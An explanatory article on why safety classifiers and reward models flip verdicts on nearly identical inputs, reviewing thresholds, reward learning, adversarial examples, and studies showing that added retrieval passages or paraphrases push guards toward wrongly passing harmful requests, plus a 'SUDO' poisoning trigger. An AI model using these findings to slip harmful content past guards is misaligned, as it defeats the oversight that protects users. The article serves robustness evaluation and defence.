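# Why safety classifiers and reward models can fail on nearly identical inputs

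## What are safety classifiers and reward models, and what is a failure region?

A safety classifier is a learned model that labels a text or an image as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen what users send in and what the chatbot sends back. When the classifier is itself a language model, developers call it a guard model. A reward model is a learned model that gives an answer a score, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer to others. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy, so that answers with high scores become more likely. Both kinds of model stand in for case-by-case human judgement, which they learn from a finite set of examples. Both can also give sharply different outputs for two inputs that a person would call the same.

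### From a score to a verdict

A classifier outputs a score, usually the probability that the input is unsafe, and a separate rule turns the score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts that refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, sends it to review if no label has a probability above 0.55, and lets everything else through. The system therefore refuses a prompt with probabilities of 0.43 for "unsafe" and 0.57 for "safe", but allows one with 0.42 and 0.58. The developers chose 0.43 using a set of 348 prompts, as a compromise between catching unsafe requests and blocking harmless ones. They also provide a threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe requests. At that setting the system refuses both example prompts, but it gives different verdicts to other pairs with similarly close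 scores.

Guard models get their score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next token (a word or piece of a word). *Granite Guardian* (2024) instructs the guard to output "Yes" or "No" as its first token. The method then adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" among the most probable tokens, does the same for "No", and calculates the guard's confidence from the two sums.

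Some newer guards score an answer token by token while the chatbot is still writing it. *PGuard* (2026) flags a position in the text once the probability of an unsafe category reaches its threshold, with separate thresholds for queries and responses. A guard that scores tokens still needs a rule for turning those scores into a verdict on the whole answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that a single threshold fires on isolated spikes, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores can never fire on a harmful answer of two or three words. Its own rule has one part that reacts to a single token with a very high score and another that can react from the second token on. Once either part fires, the answer counts as unsafe to the end, so one token's score can decide the verdict on the whole answer.

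Anthropic screens input to its Fable 5 model with classifiers of this kind. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a biology request that triggers a classifier goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On August 7, 2026, it announced that retraining the classifier had cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its own tests. The checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so text that the user never typed can change the result.

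### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it hard to give an answer a number and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Training data for reward models therefore consist mostly of comparisons. HelpSteer3, the public dataset on which *RRC* (2026) trained its reward models, holds about 40,500 of them. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

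$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that A is chosen is 50% when the two rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs in the dataset. This loss uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. The loss also depends only on the pairs in the dataset, and no term in it requires two wordings of the same answer to receive similar rewards.

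Suppose a reward model gives answer A 2.0 and answer B 1.6. The difference is 0.4, so the formula gives a 60% preference for A. Now someone rewords both answers without changing their meaning, and the rewards become 1.5 and 1.7. The difference is −0.2, and the preference for A falls to 45%. These changes are small, but they reverse the order, so any procedure that keeps only the higher-scoring answer now keeps B instead of A.

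*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) formally defines a reversal as a case where people prefer the same answer before and after a change to the input, but the reward model ranks the pair correctly before the change and wrongly after it. One of its examples asks when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The reward model at first ranked the right answer, August 2, 1776, above July 4. The ranking reversed after the experimenters added a sentence to each answer, warning of possible harm in the right one and offering reassurance in the wrong one. It is debatable whether the warning preserves the answer's meaning, since a reader might take it seriously. A second example is clearer on this point, because paraphrasing alone reversed the ranking of two replies to someone who feels better when drunk. In a third, the single word "SUDO" in the prompt was enough to reverse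 the ranking, but someone had deliberately tampered with the model's training data beforehand. All three examples were chosen because the reversal succeeded, so they don't show how common reversals are.

Developers use reward models mainly in post-training, the stage in which they shape a model that has already learned to predict text. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, scores open-ended answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly downloadable reward model, because no automatic check exists for their quality. The developers excluded prompts with complicated instructions from this stage because they found that the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met all the constraints.

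Reward signals at large laboratories can also respond to odd details. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a chatbot's increasing use of goblin metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers to the same problem higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI does not specify whether a learned reward model produced the signal. The answers it compared presumably differed by more than one word, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled rewording would provide.

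### Boundary, margin, flip, failure region

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which its verdict switches. If the classifier compares one score with one threshold, these are the inputs whose score equals the threshold. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that also covers classifiers with many labels. An input lies on the boundary between two labels if it receives one label and inputs arbitrarily close to it receive the other. This definition fits images well because pixel values vary almost continuously. It fits text less well because the smallest edit to a sentence is a single character, so the boundary runs between neighbouring texts and need not pass through any of them.

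The margin is the distance between a model's score and the value at which its verdict would change. A prompt that scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.43 has a margin of 0.01. For a pair of answers, the verdict changes where the rewards are equal, so the margin is the difference between the rewards, which was 0.4 in the worked example before the rewording. Where the score changes steeply, an input with a large margin may still be one word away from the boundary, because the margin measures distance in score, not in words or pixels. Anthropic uses the similar phrase "safety margin" differently, for a band of very probably harmless requests that its classifier blocks on purpose. This band reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and it does not make the score any steadier.

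A perturbation is a change made to an input that is small by some stated measure. A flip is a change of verdict, or of preference between two answers, after a perturbation that should not have caused one. Flips are convenient to count because a tester can detect an error without knowing which verdict is correct. If two inputs mean the same thing and get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. Borderline inputs, on which people themselves disagree, are a partial exception, because a flip there is a sign of arbitrariness more than error. A model that doesn't flip can still be wrong, because it can give the same wrong verdict on an input and on every paraphrase of it.

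A failure region is a set of inputs that a model gets wrong even though it gets very similar inputs right. In the worked example, if people prefer A under both wordings, the reworded pair lies in a failure region of the reward model and the original pair lies just outside it. The size of the region, and whether the two pairs count as close, depend on how one measures distance between inputs.

### Two opposite errors

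A flip is an error in which the output changes although the meaning does not. The opposite error, in which the meaning changes but the output does not, is also possible. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the first a sensitivity failure and the second an invariance failure. Both definitions compare an input that the model classifies correctly with a second input within a fixed distance of it. In a sensitivity failure, the model gives the second input a different label, while the true label is assumed to be the same. In an invariance failure, the model gives the second input the same label, but the true label, as people would assign it, is different.

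Suppose a user asks which cleaning products must never be mixed and says they want to store them separately. If a classifier labels this request safe, but labels it unsafe when "cleaning products" is changed to "household cleaners", that is a sensitivity failure. If the user's stated reason is instead to make a neighbour ill, and the classifier still labels the request safe, that is an invariance failure.

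Reducing one of these two errors tends to increase the other, as Tramèr and colleagues showed on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. By changing 20 pixels, they turned a 3 into what people read as a 5, and models that had become too insensitive to changes still answered 3. They also tested a model with certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the model's output on a given input. For 87% of the test images, the proof guaranteed the right digit under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the team made images that people read as a different digit. The model agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images made by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proofs were sound, but the assumption that changes of that size leave the digit the same was false.

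Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits, a very simple task, because no other image task had models robust enough to test. Their reasoning still largely applies to safety classifiers. A classifier that calls everything safe has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate counts in a model's favour only if the model also detects when a small edit makes a harmless request harmful.

### In what sense the failures are unpredictable

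The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used an optimisation procedure to find changes to images that were too small for people to notice but made neural networks misclassify them. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors were not specific to one network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a much faster way to produce such images and attributed their effect to the way networks add up many tiny changes.

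A trained network computes essentially the same score each time it gets the same input, so its failures are not random in the ordinary sense. They are unpredictable because the signals a user or developer would normally check can all look fine.

Average accuracy is the most obvious of these signals. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they changed each pixel by at most 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, it misclassified 99%. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that convinces only visitors who keep to the expected route. A test set contains only inputs that somebody collected, and Lee and colleagues stress that two models with similar accuracy on it can have quite different decision boundaries.

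The model's confidence is not a much better guide. In the same experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Even when nobody is tampering with the input, a guard model can match another's accuracy but give less reliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with WildGuard on held-out collections of prompts and responses. LLaDA-Guard scored 84.91 and WildGuard 84.83 on F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of alarms that were justified. But WildGuard did worse on two measures of how closely a model's probabilities match the actual labels, one of which penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily.

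A classifier can give the right verdict on many random small variations of an input and still fail on another one nearby. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and their figures support this. For one small digit-reading network from 2013, perturbations tailored to it, with an average size of 0.058, produced a wrong answer on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 produced no wrong answers, and noise of size 0.3 produced wrong answers on 5% of images. The numbers for a guard model reading text should not be expected to match these, but the limit on sampling is general. If a thousand randomly chosen neighbours all get the right verdict, that indicates at 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such neighbours get a wrong one. A neighbour with a wrong verdict may still exist, and someone searching for it deliberately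 does not have to rely on chance.

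## What counts as a small change to an input?

A flip is only an error if the change that caused it was too small to matter, so every flip rate depends on a measure of how far apart two inputs are. Researchers mainly use four measures, each of which is wrong for some pairs of inputs: the norm of the change to a numerical input, the number of edits to a text, the distance between embeddings, and a person's judgement of whether the meaning is the same.

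### Changes to numbers

A grey image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel. A perturbation is a second list, $\delta$, that someone adds to the first, and a norm is a formula that turns this second list into a single size. Three norms are common:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

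The $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, the $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. These norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. MNIST digit images have 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.25, an $L_2$ norm of 7 and an $L_0$ norm of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 for all three norms, so it is the larger change by the $L_\infty$ norm and the smaller by the other two.

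None of these norms matches how people judge similarity. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high. If it moves one column to the right, a person sees the same digit, but 40 pixels switch between black and white, which gives an $L_2$ norm of about 6.3. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into what people read as a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, which gives an $L_2$ norm of at most about 4.5. Their change was smaller than the shift in both pixel count and $L_2$ norm, even though it altered the digit people saw.

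### Edits to text

Text is made of discrete symbols, so the usual measure of a change is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Edits can be counted in characters, words or tokens, and the size of a change depends on which unit is used. For example, a single mistyped letter is one character edit, but it can split a word that a model normally reads as one token into several.

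"These tablets are safe with alcohol" and "These tablets are not safe with alcohol" are one word edit apart and have opposite meanings. "How can I quit smoking?" and "What is the best way to give up cigarettes?" are nine word edits apart, since they share no words, but most people would treat them as the same question.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested whether language models notice small edits that change the meaning. A language model edited 50 exercises from the programming practice site LeetCode by replacing one word at a time, for example "max" with "min", up to ten times per exercise. Other models wrote code for the edited exercises, which was then run against the original tests. If the code still passed, the model had presumably solved the original exercise. By this criterion, only 54% of the answers reacted to the edits when the prompt kept the original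 function name. Replacing that name with a neutral one lowered the median pass rate from 46% to 34%, so a descriptive name seems to lead models back to the exercise they already know.

The 54% is a rough figure. The models failed around 8–15% of the exercises even before any edit, so some apparent reactions to an edit are ordinary mistakes. An edited exercise may also still be compatible with the original tests, and passing them is then not an error. The sample was small, and the experimenters took one answer per prompt, with word choice partly random. Still, many answers passed the original tests after an edit meant to make them fail. These are invariance failures in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues, and a test that treated every one-word edit as harmless would have counted them as stable behavior.

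### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model assigns to a text. Texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings is the cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Embedding distance works much better than edit distance for the two questions about smoking, because a good embedding model places them close together. But the model also tends to place the two sentences about tablets close together, since they share a subject and nearly every word. A tester who treated every pair below some embedding distance as paraphrases could therefore count a correct change of verdict as a flip.

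A small change can also be mistaken for a large one. Ismailov and Asanova used Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model, to measure how far the models' written reasoning moved from the original as the edits accumulated. They put the distance at which a reader would notice a difference at about 0.30. More than half of the explanations that had moved at least that far came with code that still passed the original tests, so the programs apparently still solved the old exercise.

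A cut-off such as 0.30 is also specific to one embedding model, because another model would give different distances for the same texts. Distances tend to bunch together in spaces with many dimensions, which makes any cut-off between near and far harder to choose.

### A person's judgement that the meaning is the same

Asking people whether two inputs mean the same thing comes closest to what the definition of a flip requires, but it is slow and people make mistakes. Many readers would say that "Nobody under 18 may buy this" and "You must be over 18 to buy this" mean the same. Read literally, the first rule allows someone who turned 18 today to buy the product and the second does not. A classifier that checks purchases against the rule would be right to give that customer different verdicts under the two rules.

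People also disagree about the correct verdict on a single input. For *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer security questions, such as whether the output of a software tool contains a hidden instruction. Two reviewers with a background in AI and security independently answered 280 of these questions and gave the same answer to 261, or 93%. They agreed on all 180 questions about tool outputs or about applying a written rule. On the other 100, such as whether a record of network traffic came from an attack, they agreed on 81, and both considered the evidence sufficient on only 28. Many of these 100 questions are borderline inputs, where a flipped verdict is more arbitrary than wrong.

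### Why a flip count needs a baseline

Suppose a tester rewords 1,000 prompts and 60 verdicts change. The tester can't attribute all 60 changes to the rewording, because some verdicts change when the same prompt is scored twice. The share of verdicts that change on an identical prompt is the placebo flip rate.

One cause is that some guards sample their verdict, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If such a guard gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%, two runs on the same prompt disagree about half the time. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the guard always choose the most probable token.

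Temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs, because computers round, and a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large network adds up an enormous number of products, and small differences accumulate.

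The order of these sums changes with how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the chip splits up the sums. The company asked an open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the engineers forced the chip to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26.

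Rounding can only change a verdict if the score is already very close to the threshold. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple classifier that sums 1,000 products and compares the result with a threshold. The team started with inputs exactly on the decision boundary and moved them away in steps of one trillionth. In 1,000 ordinary runs per input, verdicts stopped changing after 700 steps. When the team tried many possible orders of addition, which changes the rounding, verdicts stopped changing after 2,400 steps. These distances are tiny, although they grow at lower numerical precision. The team also tested graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. Without any attack, average accuracy was 405 of 500 items whether or not the order of addition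 was fixed. A deliberate search for the worst order lowered it only to 402.

For commercial large language models, the baseline can be much higher than these distances suggest. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) studied language models as judges, which pick the better of two answers or grade a single answer. He kept each judge's version fixed, set the temperature to zero and ran every item ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, changed 4.9%. It changed about 40% of its verdicts on the items where its verdict ever varied, so the changes came from roughly an eighth of the items. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

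If the 1,000 reworded prompts had a placebo flip rate of 4.9%, about 49 verdicts would have changed without any rewording. Rewording would then account for only about 11 of the 60 flips. The difference between two such counts varies by about 10 by chance, so the test would be too small to show that rewording had any effect. The same caution applies to the flip rates that researchers report for guard models.

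The baseline should also use the same items, because some items are much closer to the boundary than others. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this when they studied how language models respond to a user who disputes their answer. They replayed each conversation with the user's one-line objection and again without it, running about 760,000 replays across eleven models. The effect of the objection was several times larger near a model's boundary. But about half of the total effect in the most affected cases came from items on which the model was certain, so flips also happen away from the boundary.

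### Stable accuracy can hide flips

Developers often test robustness by comparing average accuracy before and after a perturbation. This comparison misses flips that cancel each other out. Chen and colleagues reworded 100 test questions from each of their 14 tasks, which gave 1,400 pairs. Their largest model, with 9 billion parameters, got 90.71% of the original questions right and 90.64% of the paraphrases. The difference is one answer. But the model gave the same answer to both versions in only 96.43% of pairs, so 50 answers changed. Their percentages translate into these counts:

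| | Right on the paraphrase | Wrong on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 1,245 | 25 |
| Wrong on the original | 24 | 106 |

Of the 50 answers that changed, 25 switched between right and wrong in one direction and 24 in the other, so the number of correct answers changed by only one even though 49 answers switched. The remaining answer went from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Two accuracies of about 90.7% are compatible with anywhere from 1 to 261 answers switching between right and wrong, or up to 18.6% of the pairs, so finding the actual number requires comparing the answers pair by pair.

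Averages over several tasks can hide even more. Paraphrasing lowered the same model's accuracy from 95% to 89% on one of the network-traffic tasks but raised it from 88% to 95% on another. On a task about whether a vehicle's messages had been manipulated, accuracy changed by one point, although 23 of the 100 answers changed.

These flips seem to come from the wording. Chen and colleagues reran the three smaller models on one question at a time, which removes the influence of batch size. The predictions stayed the same, including on all 163 pairs where the answers had differed. They report no such rerun for the largest model, so some of its 50 changes could be numerical noise.

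Ayyagari found the same pattern in rankings. About one verdict in twenty changed across the ten reruns, but the main judge always put the same models in its top groups, and no model's overall win or loss against the reference model was reversed. That may be stable enough for ranking models, but a correct average doesn't help a user whose one request gets refused.

### A drift of one degree, or of thirty-one

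Some safety classifiers take as input an embedding from a larger language model, rather than the text itself. When the developer updates that model, the same text gets a different embedding, so the classifier's input changes even though the edit distance is zero. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this situation in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper from March 2026, and reported that a very small drift in the embeddings makes such classifiers useless.

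The team took 10,000 comments from news websites, half of them toxic according to human raters, and turned each into an embedding of length 1. They trained a logistic regression on these embeddings. This linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Then they froze the classifier and shifted the embeddings of 2,000 test comments by increasing amounts $\sigma$ in three ways: with separate random noise for every coordinate of every comment, with one fixed vector added to all comments, and with a rotation.

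They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher}}{\text{number of all pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment}}$$

A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. If three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Adding 0.1 to all five scores leaves their order and the AUC unchanged. With a threshold of 0.45, however, it would change one verdict, because the toxic comment that scored 0.4 would now score 0.5.

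Before the drift, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% with $\sigma$ below 0.01, but at $\sigma = 0.028$ it was 0.4975, no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence only fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 0.8. A linear classifier's confidence depends only on the score's distance from the threshold, so it can stay high when noise pushes the score to the wrong side. A developer who monitored average confidence would have seen a modest dip while the accuracy was 51.7%.

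Sahoo and colleagues describe a $\sigma$ of 0.02 as a drift of about one degree. Their formulas don't support this for the random noise. The calculations that follow are not in the paper, but anyone can repeat them from the formulas in its appendix. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

against an embedding of length 1. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so the angle between the old and the new embedding is about $\arctan(0.60)$, or 31 degrees. Noise of 0.02 sounds small, but a typical coordinate of such an embedding is only about 0.033 in size. The experimenters changed each number by more than half its usual value, and a classifier that copes badly with that is much less surprising than one that fails after a drift of one degree.

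The figure of one degree fits the fixed vector, since adding a vector of length 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1.1 degrees. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, as in the example with 0.1, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards changes the order of the scores only slightly. Many verdicts at a fixed threshold could change, but the AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it should hardly move. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that all three kinds of drift lowered the AUC to roughly 0.46–0.52 at the largest magnitude. Either the experiment did something other than what the formula describes, or the figure for the fixed vector is wrong.

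Their explanation for the sharp threshold also predicts less damage than they measured. They assume a typical score of 1 and, at $\sigma = 0.02$, noise in the score with a standard deviation of about 0.60. Noise of that size flips the sign of a score of 1 in about 5% of cases, far below the 50% that would make the sign random.

The paper also concludes that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. One of its measures of separation, the silhouette score, was 0.245 for the base model's embeddings and 0.198 for the instruction-tuned model's. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion, so the difference could just as easily come from size as from tuning. The paper lists only one random seed, so readers can't tell how much either score would vary between runs.

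Retesting a classifier on labelled examples after every model update is still sensible, because average confidence is a poor indicator of errors, whatever their cause. Sahoo and colleagues list how far real updates move embeddings among their open questions.

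## How often do safety classifiers change their verdict on nearly identical inputs?

Published flip rates for guard models range from zero to more than 80%. The guards differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from how the researchers changed the inputs and counted the flips. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. One added harmless documents to a query, another paraphrased a chatbot's answer, and the most recent reworded or translated a user's request.

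### Adding harmless documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the chatbot answers. A guard that screens the whole prompt then receives the documents along with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the added documents change the guard's verdict.

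The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and retrieved the five best-matching English Wikipedia passages for each. Every passage had at least 1,000 characters, so the added text was usually much longer than the query. Five guards labelled each query with and without the passages, at temperature zero. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were different sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly published general-purpose model, prompted to act as guards.

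An encyclopedia passage doesn't make a harmful request harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of them changed. The rate ranged from about 3% to 24% across guards, and on average 72% of a guard's changes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst on both measures. Out of every 1,000 harmful queries, it changed its verdict on about 240, letting through about 216 it had previously caught and catching about 24 it had previously missed.

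The team repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries from two collections used to measure over-refusal. With five passages, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For both harmful and harmless queries, about 70% of flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". The team suggests that guards associate encyclopedic text with harmless content, or that a more complex input makes them less certain, so they default to "safe".

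This drift toward "safe" also helps show that the flips are not just noise. The team reports no placebo flip rate, so some flips may be noise of the kind Ayyagari measured. But random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they can't explain why the share of harmful queries the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. At least 7.3 of the 10.9 points must come from the documents. The other 3.6 could be noise, or real effects that cancel out.

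A single added passage caused most of the flips, and adding up to ten raised the flip rate only slightly for most guards. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones lowered the rate for three guards and raised it for the other two. A different search method lowered it for all five, but many flips remained.

Guards also screen answers, so the team tested them on 54,179 answers that eight language models had written to the harmful queries. The team added the passages only to the question shown with each answer and left the answer unchanged. On average, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable guard on queries but the least stable on answers, at about 15%, so a guard's flip rate on one task doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. The team also checked 200 flips on answers by hand, 150 from this test and 50 from a matching one with harmless queries.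 Of the 200, 63.5% went from right to wrong. Because 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", the drift toward "safe" was much weaker for answers than for queries.

Two simple remedies helped only a little. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on answers. With the same setting, the smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. A prompt telling the guard to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for all five guards on answers and for three on queries. On queries, though, the prompt raised the share of flips that went from right to wrong for four of the five guards.

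### Paraphrasing the answer

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, changed the judged text rather than adding documents. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of subtly hateful statements about social groups. The same model then paraphrased each answer and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. Six guards scored the results: a smaller and a larger version each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. In this study a high score means "safe", and the verdict changes at 0.5.

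In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, and therefore safe answers, although the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe.

The researchers also wrote sets of refusals by hand to separate wording from meaning more carefully. The larger Llama Guard gave each of the 19 reworded refusals an average score of at least 0.959 across prompts, so it nearly always recognized them as safe. Despite these high averages, 12 of the 19 had a score that differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that large always crosses the threshold and changes the verdict.

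For the automatic paraphrases, flip rates depended heavily on the guard's score for the original answer. When the original scored at least 0.75, between 0.06% and 0.80% of answers had a paraphrase with the opposite verdict, depending on the guard. The range was 24–83% for scores between 0.25 and 0.75, and 36–75% for scores of at most 0.25, which are confident unsafe verdicts.

These figures count an answer as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, which makes them higher than the rate per paraphrase. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of flipping, independently of the others, ten paraphrases would produce at least one flip in 40% of cases:

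$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The rates for confidently unsafe answers are also imprecise. Values such as 50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00% are typical of very small samples, whereas a rate of 0.06% for confidently safe answers requires well over a thousand. Pinneri and Louizos nevertheless give the three score ranges equal weight in their average flip rate. For the larger Llama Guard, the average is the mean of 50.00%, 83.33% and 0.25%, or 44.53%. The share of all its answers that flipped is probably lower, because most answers probably fell in the range where 0.25% did.

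Some of the flips may also be correct, because some paraphrases may change the meaning. The researchers tested their paraphrase filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' cut-off for having nearly the same meaning. At a much stricter setting, 92% did, but the filter accepted only 6.5% of all the pairs that met the cut-off. The share is probably higher for the actual paraphrases, since most of them should preserve the meaning even before filtering.

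### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrases to train the guards, without any human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the method chooses one target score $\hat{p}$ and trains the guard to give every paraphrase that score. If the guard currently gives the $n$ paraphrases the scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, training minimizes the average distance from the target:

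$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Different ways of choosing the target can give very different values. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. The mean is 0.49 and the median is 0.30. The method instead converts the scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and uses their quartiles to check whether they are skewed. Here they are skewed upwards, because most are low and two are high. The target is then the 25th percentile, 0.25, and training pulls all five scores toward that "unsafe" value. If the scores are skewed downwards, the target is the 75th percentile. If they are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th, which leans slightly toward "unsafe".

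With the mean as the target, the guards often changed their verdicts even less, but accuracy fell by 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Their scores had drifted upwards, towards safe, and some guards no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe. This stability is trivial, because a classifier that calls nearly everything safe rarely changes its verdict.

The percentile rule avoids that drift, but it still follows the majority. If a guard scores three versions of a harmful answer as safe and two as unsafe, the target can end up on the safe side, and training then pushes the guard to score all five as safe. The method has no labels to correct this error, so it depends on the original guard being right about most wordings.

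Averaged over the six guards, training lowered the mean flip rate over the three score ranges by about 58% and raised accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people have labelled for safety, by about 1.6 percentage points. The paper's figure of 2.5% for accuracy is the relative increase. The last column of the table gives the share of confidently safe answers for which at least one version in a style not seen in training, such as legal jargon or pirate talk, flipped the verdict. The table gives all values before and after training.

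| Guard | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Flips in unseen styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 72.5 → 74.5 | 0.256 → 0.183 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 68.7 → 72.0 | 0.283 → 0.185 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 80.8 → 82.9 | 0.087 → 0.127 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 0.047 → 0.089 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 47.7 → 49.1 | 0.483 → 0.444 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
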